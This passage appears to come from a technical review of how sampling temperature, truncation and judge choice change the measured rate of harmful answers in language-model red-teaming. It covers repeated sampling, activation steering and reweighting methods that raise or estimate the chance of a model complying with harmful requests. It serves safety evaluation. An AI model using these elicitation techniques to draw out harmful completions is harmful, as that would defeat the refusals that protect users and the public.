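Llama's one-sample success rate is 12% at both T = 0.7 and T = 1, but with 1,000 samples it is 61% at T = 0.7 and 71% at T = 1. This suggests that the higher temperature makes some prompts riskier and others less risky, which must be true if the average harmful rates really are equal. The earlier example showed the same effect, with temperature changing the at-least-one figure far more than the average. Confirming it for Llama would require the rates for individual prompts.

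Beyer and colleagues compared greedy answers with single samples across all their experiments, including those with altered prompts. The success rates were 16.43% for greedy answers and 14.07% for samples, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). This does not establish that the averages are equal, and even if they were, results on individual prompts could differ greatly between the two methods.

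For Llama 3.1 8B, the experiments also covered temperatures up to 2. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 1,000 samples peaked near T = 1, then dropped sharply as the text became incoherent. This fits the earlier account of a rise followed by a collapse. A prompt with a harmful rate of 1% would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer in 1,000 samples, so many prompts' rates must have fallen well below 1%.

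Howard and colleagues found the opposite trend for the same model between T = 1 and T = 2. The two studies used different prompts and counted different things, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the change of truncation rule plausibly explains the difference. Without truncation, Llama's output soon becomes incoherent as temperature rises above 1, whereas with P-less it remains coherent enough to produce non-refusals at T = 2. A controlled test would use the same prompts and judge with and without truncation.

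### How judges treat incoherent text

The definition of failure can determine whether the measured failure rate rises or falls with temperature. Suppose a model refuses every request under greedy decoding and gives the following mix of answers at two positive temperatures. The last two rows apply different scoring rules to the same answers.

| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
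| Coherent refusals | 85% | 40% |
| Coherent harmful answers | 5% | 2% |
| Incoherent text | 10% | 58% |
| Failures if incoherent text counts | 15% | 60% |
| Failures if only coherent harmful answers count | 5% | 2% |

Under Broadwater's rule, failures would quadruple, even though harmful answers fell by more than half. The share of preserved refusals, as Howard and colleagues define it, would fall from 85% to 40%, while their rate of coherent non-refusals would fall from 5% to 2%. All these figures are correct, but only the share of coherent harmful answers is the harmful rate as defined here.

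Judge errors can also hide a change. If a judge mistakenly flagged one in 20 incoherent answers as harmful, the measured harmful rates would be 5.5% and 4.9%, hiding most of the fall. Howard and colleagues added their detector because they consider refusal judges unreliable on degenerate text. Among other things, it flags text to which a small language model assigns very low probability. It also flags text in which more than 10% of the letters are outside the basic English alphabet, so a fluent harmful answer in Russian would count as degenerate.

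The panel of judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 answers. In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the answer a refusal and most of the annotators didn't, so the study may slightly undercount non-refusals. This comparison excluded degenerate text, so it doesn't measure the panel's accuracy on such text.

Judges that look for standard refusal phrases have a different problem, because temperature changes the wording of refusals. Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers to the harmful requests it had refused greedily:

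| Sampled answer | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with other wording | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Degenerate or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

According to the panel, refusals fell by about 3 percentage points from T = 1 to T = 2, but a judge that recognised only the standard refusal openings would measure a fall of about 25 points.

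StrongREJECT's judge also makes many mistakes. Beyer and colleagues asked two people to check 400 answers it had flagged from their experiments with both altered and unaltered prompts. Only 59% of the flagged greedy answers were harmful. When the judge had flagged just one of several samples for a prompt, the figure was 54%. Most of these answers came from temperatures of 0.7 or below, so the error rate could differ on the stranger text produced at higher temperatures.

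### Gaps between the tested temperatures

Most of these experiments used only three or four widely spaced temperatures. Broadwater tested nothing between T = 0 and T = 0.5, and Howard and colleagues tested nothing between greedy decoding and T = 1, so both would have missed the peak at T = 0.2 in the earlier example with openings A, B and C.

Length limits also affect where a rate rises or falls. Howard and colleagues stopped each answer after 128 tokens, which gives the model fewer chances to become incoherent. The limit may also cut off a harmful answer before it gives useful instructions, or a compliant-sounding one before it refuses. They had two other language models classify the refusals from greedy decoding that their safeguard missed. Of these, 31 opened as if complying and declined later, typically about 22 tokens in. Requests that take longer to answer could produce a different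 curve, even with the same model and truncation rule.

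## What a rate at one temperature says about another

A harmful answer that turns up once in 100 million samples at T = 0.5 may turn up once in 10,000 at T = 1. In principle, you can sample at a raised temperature, where harmful answers are common enough to count, and then calculate the rate at the temperature users get. But the obvious shortcut can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the exact method usually fails for long answers.

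### Which settings deployed models use

The newest commercial models mostly don't let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from their requests unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users can't set a temperature for those two.

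Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.7 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Some Claude models accept a temperature, but AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude on Amazon's cloud service, gives 1 as both the default and the maximum, so testers there can only lower it from the default.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that contain these settings but ignore the values, and Google plans to make future models return an error instead. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the same behaviour. A tester who asked one of these models for answers at T = 0, 1 and 2 would get three samples from the same distribution and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the harmful rate. For Gemini 3 models that still accept a temperature, Google strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and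 warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. If the model uses these values, it samples from a truncated distribution that users can't change, and some harmful completions may have a probability of exactly zero. Google Cloud says top-p excludes tokens before temperature is applied to the rest, but at T = 1 the order makes no difference.

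Converting rates between temperatures is therefore mainly a task for developers, who can change their own models' settings, and for people who test open-weight models. If the deployed temperature is 1, raising it makes many models start to lose coherence.

### Extending a line in 1/T

If sampling is not truncated and the greedy answer is harmless, the harmful rate at low temperatures is approximately A × exp(−G/T), so its logarithm plotted against 1/T is a straight line. A tester could measure the rate at two raised temperatures, draw a line through the logarithms and extend it to the deployed temperature.

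The earlier example with a compliant opening and 100 coherent tokens has a known rate at every temperature, so it can serve as a test. The true rate at T = 0.5 is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸.

| Temperatures used for the line | Predicted rate at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.3 and 1.5 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |

The first line is accurate because the text is almost always coherent at both temperatures. At T = 1.2, incoherence has already removed a quarter of the harmful answers, so the rate seems to grow more slowly with temperature than it does at lower temperatures. This makes the second line's prediction five times too high. Between T = 1.3 and T = 1.5 the rate falls as temperature rises, so the third line slopes the wrong way and predicts a probability far above 1.

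All three predictions are too high because the log-probability of a single completion is a concave function of 1/T, and a line through two points on a concave curve lies above the curve everywhere outside the interval between them. The example has only one harmful completion, so the extended line gives an upper limit on its probability, although the limit may be useless.

A harmful set with many completions has no such guarantee, because its log-rate can also curve upwards. In the example with openings A, B and C, the harmful rate is 2.1% at T = 1.2 and 4.4% at T = 2. A line through these two points predicts a rate of about 1.7 in a million at T = 0.2, but the true rate is 35.3%. The rise between the two temperatures comes from answers that open with C, whereas nearly all the harmful answers at T = 0.2 open with B, which a tester could not learn from the two measured rates alone.

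Extending the line also magnifies sampling error. For the line through T = 1.0 and T = 1.2, the predicted log-rate at T = 0.5 is seven times the log-rate measured at T = 1.0 minus six times the log-rate measured at T = 1.2. If the tester finds 100 harmful answers at each temperature, each rate has a standard error of about 10%, but the predicted rate has a standard error of about a factor of 2.5. Finding those answers would take about 1.3 million samples, compared with 10 billion to find 100 harmful answers at T = 0.5, but the prediction would also be five times too high on average.

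Truncation makes extrapolation fail in a different way. Suppose the deployed system uses T = 1 with min-p 0.1 after temperature, and the only compliant opening is 4 logits below the refusal. Min-p keeps that opening only at temperatures above about 1.74, so tests at T = 1.8 and T = 2 find harmful answers. A line through the logarithms of those two rates gives a positive rate at every temperature, but the rate at T = 1 is exactly zero. Tests closer to T = 1 could show that harmful answers disappear, but no smooth curve fitted to the logarithms could predict it.

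Jones and colleagues also extrapolate rates, often accurately, but over the number of queries rather than over temperature, so their results don't support fitting a line in 1/T.

### Exact reweighting

A tester who can calculate the probability of each sampled text does not need to guess the shape of the curve. Let P_s(y) be the probability of a completion y under the settings used for sampling, and P_d(y) its probability under the deployed settings. The deployed harmful rate is

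r_d = Σ P_d(y) = Σ P_s(y) × [P_d(y)/P_s(y)]

where both sums run over the harmful set. The second sum is an average over completions drawn with the sampling settings, in which each harmful completion counts for its weight w(y) = P_d(y)/P_s(y) and each harmless one counts for zero. With n samples, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful completion and 0 for a harmless one. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues use the same formula with an altered model as the sampler. They note that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true rate.

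When the two settings differ only in temperature, the logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term per token:

log w(y) = Σₜ [(β_d − β_s) × zₜ(yₜ) − log Zₜ(β_d) + log Zₜ(β_s)]

The tester needs both softmax totals at every step, which the one-pass scoring method described earlier provides.

For example, take the compliant opening with a gap of 9.21. Suppose that only the refusal competes with it and that every answer after it is harmful, and consider only the opening token. At T = 2 its probability is 0.99%, so 1,000 samples contain about ten compliant openings. Each has a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.0099, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate for T = 0.5 is therefore 10/1,000 × 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, which matches the true probability. Direct sampling at T = 0.5 would need 100 million draws on average to produce one such opening.

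Reweighting also handles truncation correctly. A sampled completion that the deployed rule cuts has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the estimate. For completions that survive, the tester must use the renormalised probabilities. In the min-p example above, every harmful answer sampled at T = 2 would get a weight of zero, and the estimate for T = 1 would be exactly zero. (Such a zero still covers only the answers that the tester happened to draw.)

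The opposite mismatch makes the estimate too low. If the sampling settings exclude a harmful completion that the deployed settings allow, it never appears in the sample. No weight can make up for its absence, and there is no sign that anything is missing. Angell and colleagues avoid this by requiring the sampler to give a positive probability to every completion that the deployed model can produce. Estimating the harmful rate requires this only for the harmful completions.

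A tester who keeps the deployed truncation rule and only raises the temperature meets this condition, because raising the temperature never removes a token from the set the rule keeps. The condition can fail when the sampling software applies a default truncation rule that the deployed system lacks.

### Why reweighting fails for long texts

The weights average exactly 1 over all samples, harmful or not, as long as the sampler covers everything the deployed settings can produce, but they can be extremely uneven. If a few samples have nearly all the weight, the estimate is about as reliable as one from those few samples alone. The effective sample size measures this. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that, for a large sample, it is approximately the actual sample size divided by the average squared weight.

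For a change of temperature, the average squared weight at a single step is

Z(2β_d − β_s) × Z(β_s) / Z(β_d)²

The logarithm of this expression is log Z(2β_d − β_s) + log Z(β_s) − 2 log Z(β_d), which measures how strongly log Z curves around β_d. The second derivative of log Z is the variance of the logit. If that variance has the same value v at every step and every temperature, the logarithm is exactly v × (β_d − β_s)². Over L steps, the effective share of the sample is therefore

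exp(−L × v × (β_d − β_s)²)

The share shrinks exponentially with length. With v = 2 and a deployed temperature of 1, it takes these values:

| Sampling temperature | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 96% | 64% | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 85% | 19% | under 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 57% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 11% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Only the weights of harmful completions affect the estimate of the harmful rate, and length doesn't hurt that estimate if those weights are all equal. They are equal in the example with 100 coherent tokens because every harmful sample is the same text. About 29,000 draws at T = 1.2 would contain ten harmful answers, each with a weight of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and would give the rate at T = 0.5 with a relative standard error of about 32%. Reweighting therefore needs far fewer samples in this example than the linear fit in 1/T, which was also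 biased.

Real harmful answers vary in wording, so their weights vary too. Suppose 200 tokens follow the compliant opening, the logits at each step have a variance of 2, and every answer with that opening is harmful. Sampling at T = 1.2 instead of T = 1 makes the opening 4.6 times as common. But after reweighting, the effective number of harmful samples is only exp(−11.1) of the actual number, or about one in 67,000. Estimating the rate at T = 1 from these samples would take about 14,000 times as many draws as sampling at T = 1 directly.

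Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in a real model, in work published in October 2026. They sampled at T = 1 and weighted the samples towards the power distribution with exponent 4. The random draws alone gave the logarithm of the weight a standard deviation of 4.6 per token. Over a block of 64 tokens this grows to 4.6 × √64, or about 37, which is a factor of about 10¹⁶ between the weights of two samples. One of the 16 samples received essentially all the weight from the first block onwards, so the effective sample size was 1, the lowest possible value.

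Their task differed from converting a harmful rate. Weights for token-by-token temperature would include a normaliser at each step, which would probably offset part of the spread. An exponent of 4 corresponds to T = 0.25, a large change from T = 1. When they sampled at T = 0.25 instead, the effective share rose to between 39% and 64%. The figures illustrate how fast the weights can spread, but a tester would have to measure the spread for their own settings and prompts.

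A failed reweighting is easy to mistake for a low harmful rate. Suppose completions are 100 tokens long, the logit variance is 2, and samples drawn at a temperature of 1.5 are reweighted to estimate the rate at 1. The average weight is 1, but if the log-weights are roughly normally distributed, the median is only about 15 in a million. The average depends on rare samples with enormous weights, which most experiments will not contain. The estimate is still unbiased because an occasional experiment gives a figure that is far too high, but most give one that is much too low. Testers should report the effective sample size among the harmful completions with the estimate, although it can look adequate even when the sample is missing the harmful completions with the largest weights.

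### Limiting the spread of the weights

One remedy is to raise the temperature only for the first few tokens, then return to the deployed setting. The later tokens have the same probability under both procedures, so their ratios are 1 and the answer's length no longer affects its weight. If the deployed temperature is 1, sampling only the first token at T = 2 makes the opening with a gap of 9.21 about 100 times as common, and every answer that starts with it has a weight of about 0.01. This helps only if the first few tokens largely determine whether the answer is harmful.

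*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, which is to combine samples from several distributions and put the distributions' weighted average probability in the denominator of each weight. If half the samples come from the deployed settings and half from a raised temperature, the denominator is at least half the deployed probability, so no weight can exceed 2. The variance of the estimate is then at most about twice that of direct sampling with the same total number of draws. This limits how much a badly chosen temperature can increase the variance, but it does not make samples from that temperature useful.

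Dorman and colleagues adjust the probabilities of whole completions instead of applying temperature token by token. They multiply each completion's probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is a measurable property of the text and λ sets the strength of the change. If φ is the completion's log-probability, this is the same as sequence-level tempering with 1/T = 1 − λ. Sampling from such distributions requires repeatedly revising whole texts, as in Karan and Du's algorithm. They tested the approach on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, partly to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They did not study harmful answers.

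### Making harm more likely without heat

Raising the temperature affects every token choice, including thousands unrelated to harm. Angell and colleagues instead use activation steering to make the model comply more often. They take the difference between the model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text. They then reweight the steered model's harmful answers to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

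The importance weights on the steered model's samples can also vary more as answers get longer, so Angell and colleagues keep the sampling close to the original model. They either mix the two models' next-token probabilities at every step, or sample only the first few tokens from the steered model and let the original finish the answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, mixing proportion and switching point, picking the combination that best matches the harmful answers. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Because they sample at the deployed temperature, incoherent text is less of a problem than when the temperature is raised.

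Interpolating between models avoids reweighting. A tester blends the logits of the original model with those of an altered version that rarely refuses, measures the harmful rate for several blends in which harm is common, and extrapolates to the original model. The log-probability of a fixed completion is a concave function of the blending proportion, for the same reason that it is concave in 1/T. A straight-line extrapolation therefore gives an upper limit on the log-probability of one completion, but it can underestimate that of a whole harmful set, for example if the original model's most likely harmful answers are ones that the altered model seldom gives.

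A third approach needs no altered model at all. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model but spend more of the sampling budget on promising beginnings:

1. Start many answers to the same prompt, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1.
2. Pause after a fixed number of tokens and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, judging by the model's internal activations.
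3. Give each group about the same number of places. Copy partial answers in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones.
4. Divide each group's total weight equally among the answers now in it, then continue generating.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, and add up the weights of the harmful ones.

The estimate is provably unbiased however the answers are grouped, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. Since the tokens come from the original model, the method can use the deployed temperature and truncation rule directly, without calculating probability ratios. The tester can also reuse the samples after adopting a different definition of harm, whereas a steered model chosen for one definition may miss answers that count under another.

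However, the method can copy only beginnings that have already appeared. If harm depends on a single opening token with a probability of 10⁻⁸, a thousand partial answers will almost certainly contain no compliant opening to copy. The method works better when an answer becomes harmful through several moderately unlikely steps, because at each pause the tester can keep the answers that have taken the first few. The method also requires continuing from a partial answer, which Google no longer allows for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Outside testers of such a model can only draw complete answers at its fixed settings, which measures the deployed rate directly but requires very many draws when harm is rare.
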